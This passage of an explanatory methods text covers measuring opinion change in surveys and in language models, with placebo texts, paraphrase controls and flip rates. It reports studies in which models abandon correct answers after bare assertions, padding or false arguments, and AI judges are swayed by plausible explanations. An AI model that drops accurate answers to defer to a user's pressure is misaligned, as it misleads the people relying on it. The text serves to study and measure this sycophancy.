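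A method published by the sociologist David Heise in 1969 shows how researchers try to separate noise from real change. Two interviews aren't enough, because a low correlation between them could come from either. With three, we can use the fact that noise affects each answer afresh, while real changes accumulate. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in people's underlying views. Let $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$ be the correlations between those underlying views from one interview to the next. The correlations between the observed answers are then

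$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}s_{23}.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability. Dividing $r_{13}$ by the reliability then gives the stability of the underlying views from the first interview to the last:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{13} = \frac{r_{13}^2}{r_{12}\,r_{23}}.$$

If the observed correlations are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the reliability is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72 and the stability is 0.25/0.36, or about 0.69. Noise therefore accounts for 28% of the variation in answers at each interview. People's views did change between the first interview and the last, but less than the raw correlation of 0.5 suggests.

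These results depend on reliability being the same at all three interviews, and on the noise in one answer being unrelated to the noise in another or to the person's view. They also depend on the assumption that views at the first interview affect views at the third only through those at the second (a first-order Markov process). *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations of this last assumption can greatly bias the estimated reliability.

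According to the same paper, the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample. In the example, lowering $r_{13}$ from 0.5 to 0.45 would raise the reliability to 0.80 and cut the stability to 0.56. Valera illustrates the method in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* with a knowledge test that 74 adults took once before a training course and twice after it. With 74 people, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a difference of 0.05 could easily arise by chance.

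A more basic problem is that the formulas estimate how much noise there is but not whether it comes from the question or the person, so they can't settle the Converse–Achen dispute. Converse's correlations were about equal for all three pairs of interviews. If all three are 0.4, the formulas give a reliability of 0.4 and a stability of exactly 1, which amounts to Achen's conclusion that views are stable and the question is noisy. But Converse's model also produces three correlations of 0.4 if 40% of people have fixed opinions and 60% toss a coin. The formulas would then give perfectly stable views for a public where most people have none.

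### Answers drawn from competing considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both explanations. They start from similar evidence: when the same Americans were asked about relations with Russia and the level of government services six months apart, only about half gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In their theory, most people have reasons, called considerations, for favoring either side of most issues. People answer a survey question by averaging over whichever considerations come to mind, which depends partly on chance and partly on what they have been thinking about recently.

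One teacher in their study felt strongly in May that government spending should increase because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher felt strongly that spending should be cut because the government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

Suppose 80% of someone's considerations favor the liberal side and they base each answer on just one of them. They will answer liberally 80% of the time and, by the earlier formula for repeat disagreement, will contradict themselves in 32% of pairs of interviews. If they consulted five considerations and went with the majority, that rate would fall to about 11%. People who think about an issue more should therefore give more stable answers, even if their considerations are just as mixed.

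To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used interviews with 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. Just after answering, half of the respondents explained what had gone through their minds. Among those whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly balanced, 50 to 59% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue, compared with 87 to 96% of those whose remarks all favored one side. But each balanced group had only 7 to 11 people, and people who have just given an answer may mention only the reasons that justify it. The other respondents discussed the issue before answering, which avoids the problem of selective reasons. Among them the relationship was weaker, with 54 to 63% of those with balanced remarks and 73 to 88% of those with one-sided remarks giving the same answer both times. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker relationship to errors in classifying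 the remarks.

They also found that mixed remarks within a single interview barely predicted instability. Like the teacher, people often sounded sure in each interview and contradicted themselves only from one interview to the next.

This theory also explains why an earlier question can change an answer without changing anyone's opinion. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia. The earlier question presumably brought fairness to mind, but it gave no one new information. An argument can also work by reminding people of a reason they already accepted, and researchers can't distinguish this from a lasting change of view using only an answer collected immediately afterwards.

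### Tests of the three explanations

*An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill and Kriesi, 2001) uses data from a survey that interviewed Swiss citizens four times over nearly two years. The questions concerned six policies to reduce pollution from cars, such as speed limits and a tax on carbon dioxide, and 669 people answered them in all four interviews. Hill and Kriesi's companion paper, *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, describes the data and the model.

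The model divides people into three groups. Opinion holders stay on one side throughout. Durable changers switch once, or form an opinion once, and then keep it. Vacillating changers can give any sequence of answers, each independent of the last. A person's group can't be observed directly, because a vacillating changer can look like an opinion holder by chance. The model therefore estimates how likely each sequence of answers would be in each group and uses this to work out the group sizes.

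If the vacillating changers had no attitudes, as Converse believed, they should agree with a policy as often as they disagree with it. Hill and Kriesi tested this by letting the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing differ. They concluded that these people's answers fit Zaller's idea of ambivalence better than they fit random guessing, and that the results also count against the measurement-error explanation. But an unequal split is not conclusive evidence of ambivalence, because people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would also produce one, even if they had no considerations about cars or pollution.

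In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) examined which people gave stable answers. They reasoned that if vague questions cause the instability, informed and uninformed people should show similar amounts of it. Earlier studies had compared people by their general political knowledge and found mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney used a more specific measure: whether respondents knew which party or candidate stood further to the left on the issue in question. They also averaged answers to several questions into one scale, which reduces measurement error.

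In six American and British comparisons using four-question scales, the correlation between interviews averaged 0.34 for people who misplaced the parties or candidates on every question and 0.82 for people who placed them correctly on every question. A given person was also more likely to stay on the same side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it, which rules out explanations based on fixed traits such as age or attentiveness. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

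This is strong evidence that the questions alone don't explain the unstable answers. Vagueness may still contribute, because a question that is clear to someone who follows the party debate can be vague to someone who doesn't. Converse made a related argument in 1964, that reliability isn't a property of the question alone. Overall, many people seem to have a leaning but express it inconsistently, and a persuasion study should try to measure that leaning.

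### Control groups and before-and-after designs

An experiment can measure the effect of an argument without settling where the noise comes from. The researcher randomly assigns some people to read the argument and others to a control group that doesn't. Random variation, news events and the experience of answering a survey affect both groups alike on average, so the difference between the groups' average answers estimates the effect of the argument. If everyone also answers the question beforehand, the estimate becomes

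$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{argument}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}.$$

For example, if average support for a policy rises from 5.2 to 6.0 among people who read the argument and from 5.1 to 5.4 among those who didn't, the estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Adjusting for people's first answers makes the estimate more precise because those answers account for much of the variation between people. If answers before and after correlate at 0.8 within each group, this adjustment removes 0.8², or 64%, of the variance. An experiment that asked only afterwards would need 2.8 times as many people to be as precise.

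Researchers have often avoided the design anyway, for fear that the first answer anchors the second. Someone who has just opposed a policy may not want to appear inconsistent ten minutes later, which would make the argument seem weaker than it is. A control group doesn't solve this, because its members have also committed themselves. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) tested for this problem in six studies by randomly assigning people to designs with or without repeated questions. Repeating the questions generally left the estimated effects unchanged and made the estimates considerably more precise.

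People may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called an experimenter demand effect. A control group can't remove this effect either if only the people who read the argument can guess its purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) deliberately created demand by telling some participants that the researchers expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. If ordinary demand effects are no stronger than these deliberate ones, the answer people would give without any demand lies between the two results. Across 11 standard tasks and around 19,000 participants, the bounds averaged a small 0.13 standard deviations.

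In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five political survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the treatment effects. Even paying participants to confirm the hypothesis didn't consistently shift their answers toward it. These findings apply mainly to anonymous online surveys, where respondents have little reason to please anyone.

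### A control group that talked about travel

A recent experiment on whether conversations with language models change people's views combines several of these methods. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans for *DeliberationBench*. Participants rated a set of policy proposals, chatted with one of six models, and then rated the proposals again. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, energy and the behavior of chatbots. Three quarters of the participants, chosen at random, discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

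The aim was to compare the changes with those in deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. The association was statistically significant for American policy questions (p = 0.02) and for questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not in the travel group (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

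Hewitt and colleagues report that participants' ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the American policy questions, and by 1.30 points for the chatbot questions. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so noise adds to them instead of canceling out. If each rating varied randomly around a fixed opinion with a standard deviation of 0.83 points, two ratings would differ by an average of 0.94 points without any persuasion. The same average for the travel group is needed to tell how much of the movement came from the conversation.

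After the policy chats, participants' ratings were more spread out than before by about 0.1 points, a highly significant increase in a before-and-after test (p < 0.01). But the difference from the control group, which was the travel group, was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). Without that control, the study would have seemed to provide much stronger evidence that chatbots polarize people.

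Talking about travel is a good control for the passage of time, being surveyed twice and using a chatbot, which could have affected opinions about chatbots, but not for ten minutes of thinking about the policy. The travel group had no reason to think about the proposals during the chat, so the comparison can't separate the effect of what the model said from the effect of people's own thinking, although Hewitt and colleagues say their results exclude this explanation. Finding a significant association in one group but not the other is also weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference, especially as the travel group was only a third as large.

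### Which methods work for language models

Control comparisons also work for models, and they are easier to run. Survey researchers need separate groups because the same person can't both read an argument and not read it. A model starts a fresh session with no memory of the last one, unless the experimenter supplies it, so the researcher can ask the same question under every condition from the same starting point. The researcher can then measure an effect for each question and use paired tests, instead of only comparing group averages.

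Fresh sessions also make the three-wave method unnecessary. If the model and its settings stay the same, there is no real change to estimate, and repeated sampling measures the noise directly. Within one conversation, the method's assumptions fail. The first answer is still in the transcript when the model gives its third, so it can influence the third directly, and a chance error in one answer can carry over into the next.

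An experiment on a model could settle part of the dispute between Converse and his critics. Converse admitted that someone perfectly torn between two sides would look like someone guessing. He expected that rewording the question slightly in favor of one side would tip the torn person's answers, while the guesser would keep guessing. Testing this on people would mean interviewing each person many times, but a researcher can ask a model each version a hundred times in an afternoon. The test would still need to account for any general tendency of the model to say yes or no.

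The reassuring results about people don't carry over easily to language models. Clifford's group found little sign that people's first answers anchor their second, and demand effects were small in online surveys. But in the experiments described earlier, a visible first answer strongly anchored Gemma 3 12B, and a user's bare opinion often changed GPT-5-mini's moral verdicts. De Quidt's method of pushing respondents in both directions should work on models, though the bounds may be very wide.

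The comparison with surveys can mislead most on sampling. The average answer of a thousand people with different experiences is some evidence about the public they come from, whereas a thousand replies from one model are all draws from the same system. They can show precisely how the model responds to the questions in the test, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to other questions.

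Suppose a study collects 20 replies to each of 50 questions, finds an overall flip rate of 50%, and the true rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is 1.6 points if we treat the 1,000 replies as independent respondents, but 4.4 points if we treat the 50 questions as a sample of the questions we could have asked. Collecting a hundred times as many replies to the same questions would reduce the latter only to 4.2 points, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it to 3.1.

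Testing more models helps researchers generalize beyond one system, but models aren't independent of each other the way randomly chosen people are. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work that found that different models' political biases are highly correlated. The same result from six models may therefore be much weaker evidence than six independent confirmations.

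## Placebo texts that test whether the reasons matter

Researchers can measure how much a user's whole message changed a model's answer by deleting the message, as in the matched control described earlier. But the message might have worked because it gave good reasons, because it named an answer, or because it added several hundred words to the conversation. To tell these apart, researchers replace the argument with a placebo text, which has the same length and position but gives no relevant reasons. Several features of an argument could each change the answer, so one placebo is rarely enough, and researchers need a series of texts that add the features one at a time.

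### A series of control texts

The examples below use the model that says New York is further north than Rome. Each row gives a text that a user might send, the text to compare it with, and what the difference between their flip rates isolates. These texts are short, but in a real test the filler, the repeated conclusion and the three arguments would all be the same length.

| Text | Example | Compared with | What the difference isolates |
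|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | Four paragraphs on houseplant care | No message | Extra text |
| Bare conclusion | "It's Rome." | No message | Contradiction and a named answer |
| Repeated conclusion | "It's Rome. The answer is Rome. It's Rome." | Bare conclusion | Length and repetition |
| Argument about another question | "Oslo is at 59.9 degrees north and Madrid at 40.4, so it's Rome." | Repeated conclusion | The form of an argument |
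| Corrupted argument | "Rome is at 40.7 degrees north and New York at 41.9, so it's Rome." | Argument about another question | Relevant subject matter |
| Full argument | "Rome is at 41.9 degrees north and New York at 40.7, so it's Rome." | Corrupted argument | Premises that support the conclusion |

Let $f$ be the share of items on which the model moves to the answer that the text supports. The content effect defined earlier is then

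$$C = f_{\text{full}} - f_{\text{repeated}},$$

with the repeated conclusion as the matched text. The last three rows of the table divide this effect into parts:

$$C = (f_{\text{full}} - f_{\text{corrupted}}) + (f_{\text{corrupted}} - f_{\text{other}}) + (f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{repeated}}).$$

Suppose the model switches its answer to Rome 2% of the time with no message, 20% after the bare conclusion, 26% after the repeated conclusion, 30% after the argument about Oslo and Madrid, 41% after the corrupted argument and 55% after the full one. The full argument raises the rate by 53 points over no message and by 29 over the repeated conclusion, which is the content effect. Only 14 of those 29 depend on the latitudes being the right way round. The other 15 come from text that resembles a relevant argument, so a content effect of 29 points wouldn't show that the model had checked the reasoning.

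Depending on what is changed, a corrupted argument can test whether the model follows the reasoning or whether it knows the facts. Swapping the two latitudes tests reasoning, because the premises no longer support the conclusion and a careful reader would notice without knowing any geography. If the user instead put Rome at 47 degrees north, the false premise would still support the conclusion, and a model that didn't know Rome's latitude might reasonably accept it. Many persuasion tests argue for wrong answers, so their full arguments already contain a false premise or a bad inference, and a corrupted version only adds a more obvious one.

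### Why no placebo is perfect

If a user replies to a geography question with filler, such as houseplant advice or a string of random words, the model may react to how strange the filler is. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, ran into this problem while studying few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes solved examples before the real question. Ovcharov measured how far the examples shifted each model's internal state, then subtracted the shift caused by random text of the same length. Random text accounted for 79% of the shift in Llama 3.3 70B but only 14% in Granite 8B.

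The subtraction changed the study's conclusion. The raw shift had a correlation of only 0.20 with how much the examples helped each model, while what remained after the subtraction had a correlation of 0.65. The 0.65 figure comes from only ten models and falls to 0.50 without Granite. Ovcharov notes that random text differs from real examples in its grammar and mix of words, so the subtraction removes more than the effect of length.

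A bare conclusion has a different flaw, because it still provides weak evidence for its answer. Suppose a model gives Rome a 45% chance of being right, and a user who gets such questions right 70% of the time says it's Rome. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 66%, so switching would be reasonable. Subtracting the effect of the bare or repeated conclusion removes this legitimate influence along with any deference. A content effect of zero therefore doesn't mean the model was wrong to change its answer.

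Placebos can also lower the flip rate. An argument about another question may make the model respond more cautiously, so subtracting that placebo's flip rate would make the real argument look stronger than it is. Because different placebos have different flaws, using several and reporting how much the estimate depends on the choice is safer.

### Padding in place of reasoning

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several such texts in a study of reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they reply. When a model argued for a wrong answer to an MMLU question, sending its thinking text to the target along with the visible argument raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 points. The persuasion rate is the share of initially correct answers that the target gave up for the persuader's answer.

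One experiment tested why the thinking text helped by replacing it with other material and keeping the visible argument in every condition. It used a single pair of small models, with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the target.

| Text in the place of the persuader's thinking | Persuasion rate | Difference from no text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% | +19.5 |
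| Padding tokens, same length | 62.3% | +16.0 |
| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% | +15.3 |
| Conclusion repeated to the same length | 70.9% | +24.6 |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% | −13.9 |

Padding tokens are meaningless markers that software normally adds to texts of different lengths so it can process them together. They produced most of the gain that the real thinking did, and the content of the thinking added only 3.5 points. The real thinking did 5.1 points worse than the repeated conclusion, which is the better control by the definition above, so the target would have moved more often if the persuader had simply restated its answer for a few hundred words.

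This result applies only to the added thinking. In the 46.3% condition, the target still read an argument with a stated answer and reasons, so that figure isn't a no-argument baseline. Measuring how much of the 46.3% those reasons caused would require a condition in which the visible message gives only the answer. The correct option was also always A, and the persuader's option was always D. When Zhao's group reversed the two, the differences between models persisted but the rates changed.

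The appendix varies the length of the replacement text, from 20 tokens to 1,000. The real thinking averaged 362 tokens.

| Added text | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

Length alone had an effect, since the rate rose steadily even when the added text was meaningless. But random tokens must do more than lengthen the message, because twenty of them raised the rate by 8.4 points, while twenty padding tokens raised it by less than one. Twenty tokens of the conclusion raised it by 16 points, as much as several hundred tokens of padding.

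Repetition seems to have mattered much less than the table suggests. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues kept the total at 362 tokens, included the conclusion sentence between one and ten times, and filled the rest with padding. The rate was about 73% with one statement and about the same with ten, so stating the conclusion once more and making the message longer were enough to produce it.

The 32.4% rate is the best evidence that content still mattered. It comes from the condition in which the target read the thinking of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in place of Hunyuan's. Zhao's group didn't match the length of this text, but length can't explain the result, because padding of every length they tried raised the rate and Gemini's thinking lowered it. They attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Some of the contradiction probably arose because Gemini's thinking sometimes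 favored the correct answer, which would have given the target reasons to keep it. Qwen2.5-7B responded to what the text said and could detect a conflict with the persuader's answer, even though coherent reasoning persuaded it no better than a repeated conclusion.

Zhao's group also tried the reverse of a placebo, removing the conclusion and leaving the reasons. Qwen2.5-7B no longer changed its answer when they hid the tokens that stated the conclusion. This result is harder to interpret because, as they acknowledge, those tokens may have been the only ones indicating which option the argument supported.

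### Reasons compared with a bare assertion

To address what Zhao's design left open, *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) compared an argument with a bare statement of its conclusion. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on 300 questions that it had answered correctly in all seven preliminary attempts. A short note said that a particular wrong option was correct. In some conditions, the note also included a false but persuasive rationale written by Claude Opus 5.5. Without a note, the model made errors about 1% of the time.

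Adding a rationale to the bare note raised the share of questions answered wrongly from 21.7% to 40.4% when the note came after the answer options, and from about 14% to 67.2% when it came before the question. These increases of about 19 and 53 points include the effect of the added length. In Zhao's experiment, padding alone added as much as 21.5 points, so length might explain the 19-point increase but probably not all of the 53-point one.

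The same rationale had nearly three times the effect when the model read it before the question, so the effect of an argument's content depends on where the argument appears. A placebo therefore has to occupy the same position as the argument it replaces. Ni repeated the experiment with independently written prompts and found the same pattern, though only on this one model.

*Challenging the Evaluator* compares full rebuttals with truncated ones and with rebuttals that give only an answer. Models accepted a rebuttal more often when it included reasoning, even if the reasoning was flawed. But casual, assertive phrasing could have more influence than the amount of reasoning, so a control text also needs to match the argument's tone.

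*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 14 models judged whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The image, question and answer stayed the same while the accompanying explanation changed. The controls included a vacuous explanation, with generic wording that could fit any answer, and a mismatched explanation, taken from a different item in the same field.

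The judges labeled some wrong answers "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. They accepted 36 to 39% of these answers when given a plausible explanation, but only 10% when the explanation was vacuous. The difference of 26 to 29 percentage points depends on the explanation's content about the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception and responded little to that content.

Mismatched explanations made all 14 judges more likely to reject answers, and raised the rejection of correct answers by 30.7 points. This resembles the 32.4% in Zhao's experiment, where text with unsuitable content did worse than no text. It also confirms that a mismatched explanation is a poor placebo on its own. Subtracting its effect would count the harm caused by the placebo as a benefit of the real explanation.

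In this study, plausible explanations made the judges less likely on average to reject both wrong and correct answers. Rejection of wrong answers fell from 42.4% to about 29%, and rejection of correct answers fell from 23.3% to about 12%. The judges' average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than plain justifications. A large content effect can therefore mean that a model responds to relevant-sounding reasons without evaluating them well.

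### An explanation written for another case

The word "placebic" comes from psychology, where Ellen Langer and colleagues used it in 1978 for justifications that contain no information. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models acting as judges. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated which of four ranges the error in each forecast of a household's weekly electricity use fell into. For some judgments, the models were also shown an explanation of how the forecasting program had reached its prediction. The placebo was an explanation of a different week's forecast.

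| Condition | Judgments | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real explanation | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| Placebo explanation | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy are tiny, but the study was too small to rule out that real explanations are quite harmful or very helpful. It used only 60 forecasts, and the estimated odds of a correct judgment with a real explanation ranged from 0.68 to 2.28 times the odds without one. For a forecast that judges get right 45% of the time without help, that means an accuracy between about 36% and 65%.

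Lukassen's group concludes that the presence of text raised the judges' confidence, whatever it said, but the evidence is fairly weak. Confidence was significantly higher with real explanations than with none (p = 0.002). The estimated effect of placebo explanations was about 60% as large and narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.051). The difference between real and placebo explanations wasn't significant either (p = 0.12), but that doesn't show that their effects were equal.

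The design also gave the real explanations little chance to help. In every condition, the judges already had the figures that the explanations restated in prose, so even an ideal reader might have learned nothing from the explanations. They also contained no argument for any of the four error ranges. The experiment is a useful example of how to build a placebo, but it is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

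### Reasons that protect an answer

Reasons can also stop a model from changing its answer, and placebos can test this too. Huang and Zhang planted texts in the model's earlier turn and then had the user object. As described earlier, a model gave up a planted verdict less often when a rationale accompanied it, even if nobody objected. Testing whether the rationale also made the user's objection less effective therefore requires subtracting the flips that happened without an objection.

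On the moral vignettes, replacing a one-line verdict with a rationale slightly reduced the effect of an opposing opinion, by an average of 3.1 points across nine models. Four of the models barely responded to the opinion in the first place, and among the other five the reduction was 6.3 points.

Much of this protection didn't depend on the reasons. Huang and Zhang wrote fillers of the same length as the real rationales, which claimed the model had thought carefully but gave no argument. These fillers protected the four Claude models only 2.2 points less than the real rationales did. Some of the effect came from the claim of careful thought, since a filler without it gave 10 points less protection against a mild objection. Removing the claim made no clear difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 when it faced an opposing opinion.

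Haiku was the only model in which the rationale's reasons clearly helped protect the answer. Its rationales protected the answer better than neutral filler did, by 14.2 points against an opposing opinion and 6.5 points against a mild objection. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the filler seemed to protect the answer slightly better than a real rationale, but the filler was 2.3 times as long, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of length.

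The arithmetic problems allowed a stricter test because Huang and Zhang could generate derivations that were certain to be correct. On 21 problems, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a correct earlier answer. When that answer contained only the final value and verdict, the user's objections raised the rate at which Sonnet abandoned it by 17 to 32 points. When it included a full step-by-step derivation, the increase was only 4 to 6 points. Filler of the same length, containing claims that the work had been checked, provided about a third of the derivation's protection against an opposing opinion and about three quarters against a mild objection. The steps had a clear additional effect only under the opposing opinion, reducing the increase by a further 16.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 28.3).

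They also corrupted one step of the derivation and carried the error through to a wrong answer. The corrupted and true derivations look alike, but after a mild objection, Sonnet corrected the corrupted derivation's answer in 57% of replies and abandoned the true derivation's answer in 6%. After "Are you sure?", the figures were 38% and 4%. In a sample of Sonnet's replies to corrupted derivations, 39% identified the bad step or gave its true value, and all of those corrected the answer. In a sample of Haiku's replies, none identified the error.

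Although Sonnet could detect bad reasoning, it corrected a wrong answer less often when the answer came with a corrupted derivation than when the wrong value was given alone. The difference was 29 points after a mild objection and 41 points after "Are you sure?". Corrupted derivations again made corrections less frequent on new problems, but the results there were too uncertain to confirm that true derivations had a protective effect.

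Ni found that worked solutions protect answers in Qwen3.5-27B too, and that it made no difference whether the prompt presented the solution as the model's own or as another participant's. In the experiments by Kumaran's group, by contrast, a visible answer discouraged Gemma 3 12B from changing its answer only if it appeared to be the model's own. However, Gemma was shown only an answer, while Qwen was also shown the reasoning. Reasoning may protect an answer through its content or its length, whoever wrote it. It also protects wrong answers. When the prompt contained no planted solution, a note giving only the correct answer fixed 80% of Qwen's wrong answers, but when Ni first showed the model its own wrong solution, the same note fixed only 23%.

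### What flip rates can establish without a placebo

Nikeghbal and colleagues designed their test to separate an argument's content from social pressure. The prompt states that some reasoning supports another choice, gives the argument, and asks for the correct answer in light of it. No user says that the model is wrong, so the test avoids the open disagreement found in many sycophancy tests, but the prompt still suggests that the first answer may be wrong. Every argument also opens with the claim that a wrong option is correct, then dismisses the alternatives without hedging.

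The study has no control condition that omits the argument, gives only its conclusion, or replaces it with a placebo text. Its flip rates therefore combine the effects of the reasons, the stated conclusion, the added text and the request to answer again.

| Target model | One sentence | Ten sentences | Average over all lengths | Average when attributed to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
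| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6% | 79.3% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4% | 71.9% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.3% | 45.8% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.4% | 20.7% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19.1% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The lack of a no-argument condition is probably a smaller problem than the lack of a condition that states only the conclusion. The models answered at temperature zero, and most models in the experiments described earlier rarely changed a visible answer when nobody objected. But Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" notes flipped many correct answers without giving any reasons, so assertion alone might produce many of the flips in this table.

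The flip rate after the full argument is an upper limit on the content effect, because the placebo flip rate subtracted from it can't be below zero. The content effect is therefore at most 17.5 points for Qwen3.5-35B and 97.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's limit is so high that the effect could be almost any size. If a placebo that stated only the conclusion flipped 95% of Llama's answers, the content effect would be about 2 points, and if it flipped 10%, the effect would be about 87 points.

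Comparisons within a model are more informative, because the features that two conditions share cancel out. In the two smaller Qwen models, ten-sentence arguments flipped about 10 percentage points more answers than one-sentence arguments did. In GPT-5.1, Gemma and the largest Qwen, longer arguments flipped slightly fewer answers, but none of these decreases was statistically clear. The overall average therefore hides some real effects of length. Each argument had to open by stating its answer, so a one-sentence argument is close to a bare conclusion. One-sentence arguments still had high flip rates, which suggests that much of the movement needed few reasons, but only a text with no reasons could confirm this.

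The 7.1-point average effect of attribution is easier to interpret because the arguments were identical in both conditions. The effect was largest in Qwen3.5-4B, at 18.7 points.

Finally, the study compares arguments written by different models. The model being challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates and the model that wrote the argument explained 12.0%, so differences between the texts had some effect. Nikeghbal's group then selected, for each question, the argument that had flipped the most models. These arguments raised Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate from 45.8% to 69.4%. Part of this increase comes from the selection, because the group chose the arguments by their success against the same models. A selected argument may also have succeeded because it named a more tempting wrong option, even if its reasons were no better than the others. To test whether the reasons mattered, the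 group would need to compare each selected argument with a text of equal length that names the same option and gives no reasons.

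## Wording, named answers and answer formats that produce flips

A placebo text controls for what the user adds to the conversation, but the way the experimenter asks the question can also change the answer. Suppose a model answers New York when asked "Which city is further north?" and Rome when asked "Which city has the higher latitude?" The two questions mean the same thing, so nothing has persuaded the model. Rewording the question this way is a prompt perturbation, an edit that shouldn't affect the answer but sometimes does. Other examples are listing the options in a different order and moving an instruction from one message to the next. If a persuasion test makes such a change between the first question and the last, or between the argument condition and its control, it will count the resulting flips as persuasion.

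### The paraphrase control

To control for this, the researcher writes the question several ways, asks each version many times without an argument, and sees how far the answers spread. They then add the argument to every version. The figures in this invented example are the percentage of replies that choose Rome.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
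| No argument | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| Argument for Rome | 32 | 36 | 41 | 47 | 54 | 42 |

If $p_w$ is the rate under wording $w$ without the argument, $p'_w$ the rate with it, and $W$ the number of wordings, the argument's effect and the spread between wordings are

$$E = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w}(p'_w - p_w), \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{W-1}\sum_w (p_w - \bar p)^2}.$$

Here $E$ is 12 points and $S$ is 7.9, so the argument had a larger effect than a typical rewording. A researcher who used wording 1 before the argument and wording 5 after it would report an effect of 34 points, while the opposite order would give −8. An effect smaller than $S$ can still be real if it is similar under every wording, but then a trivial edit to the question could have as large an effect as the argument.

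Random sampling also adds to the spread. With only 20 replies per wording, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 10 points, so a spread of 7.9 could arise even if wording made no difference. The control therefore needs repeated runs of identical prompts for comparison. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models on 40 agree-or-disagree statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question and repeated runs of each. Two replies disagreed 7.00% of the time when the wordings differed and 4.17% of the time when the wording was the same, so wording accounts for less than half of the disagreement. A related comparison, using sets of three replies, found a difference of 4.25 points. Its 95% interval excludes zero when the eight models are treated as fixed (0.97 to 7.47) but not when they are treated as a sample of models in general (−0.53 to 8.97).

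Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared rewordings with persuasion directly. They had four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed an irrelevant detail such as the weather. Persuasion cues added a short remark, such as the narrator denying any wrongdoing. Other versions retold the story from a different point of view, or left the story alone and moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message developers use for standing instructions.

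| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unchanged runs didn't all agree | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Flips after surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Flips after persuasion cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
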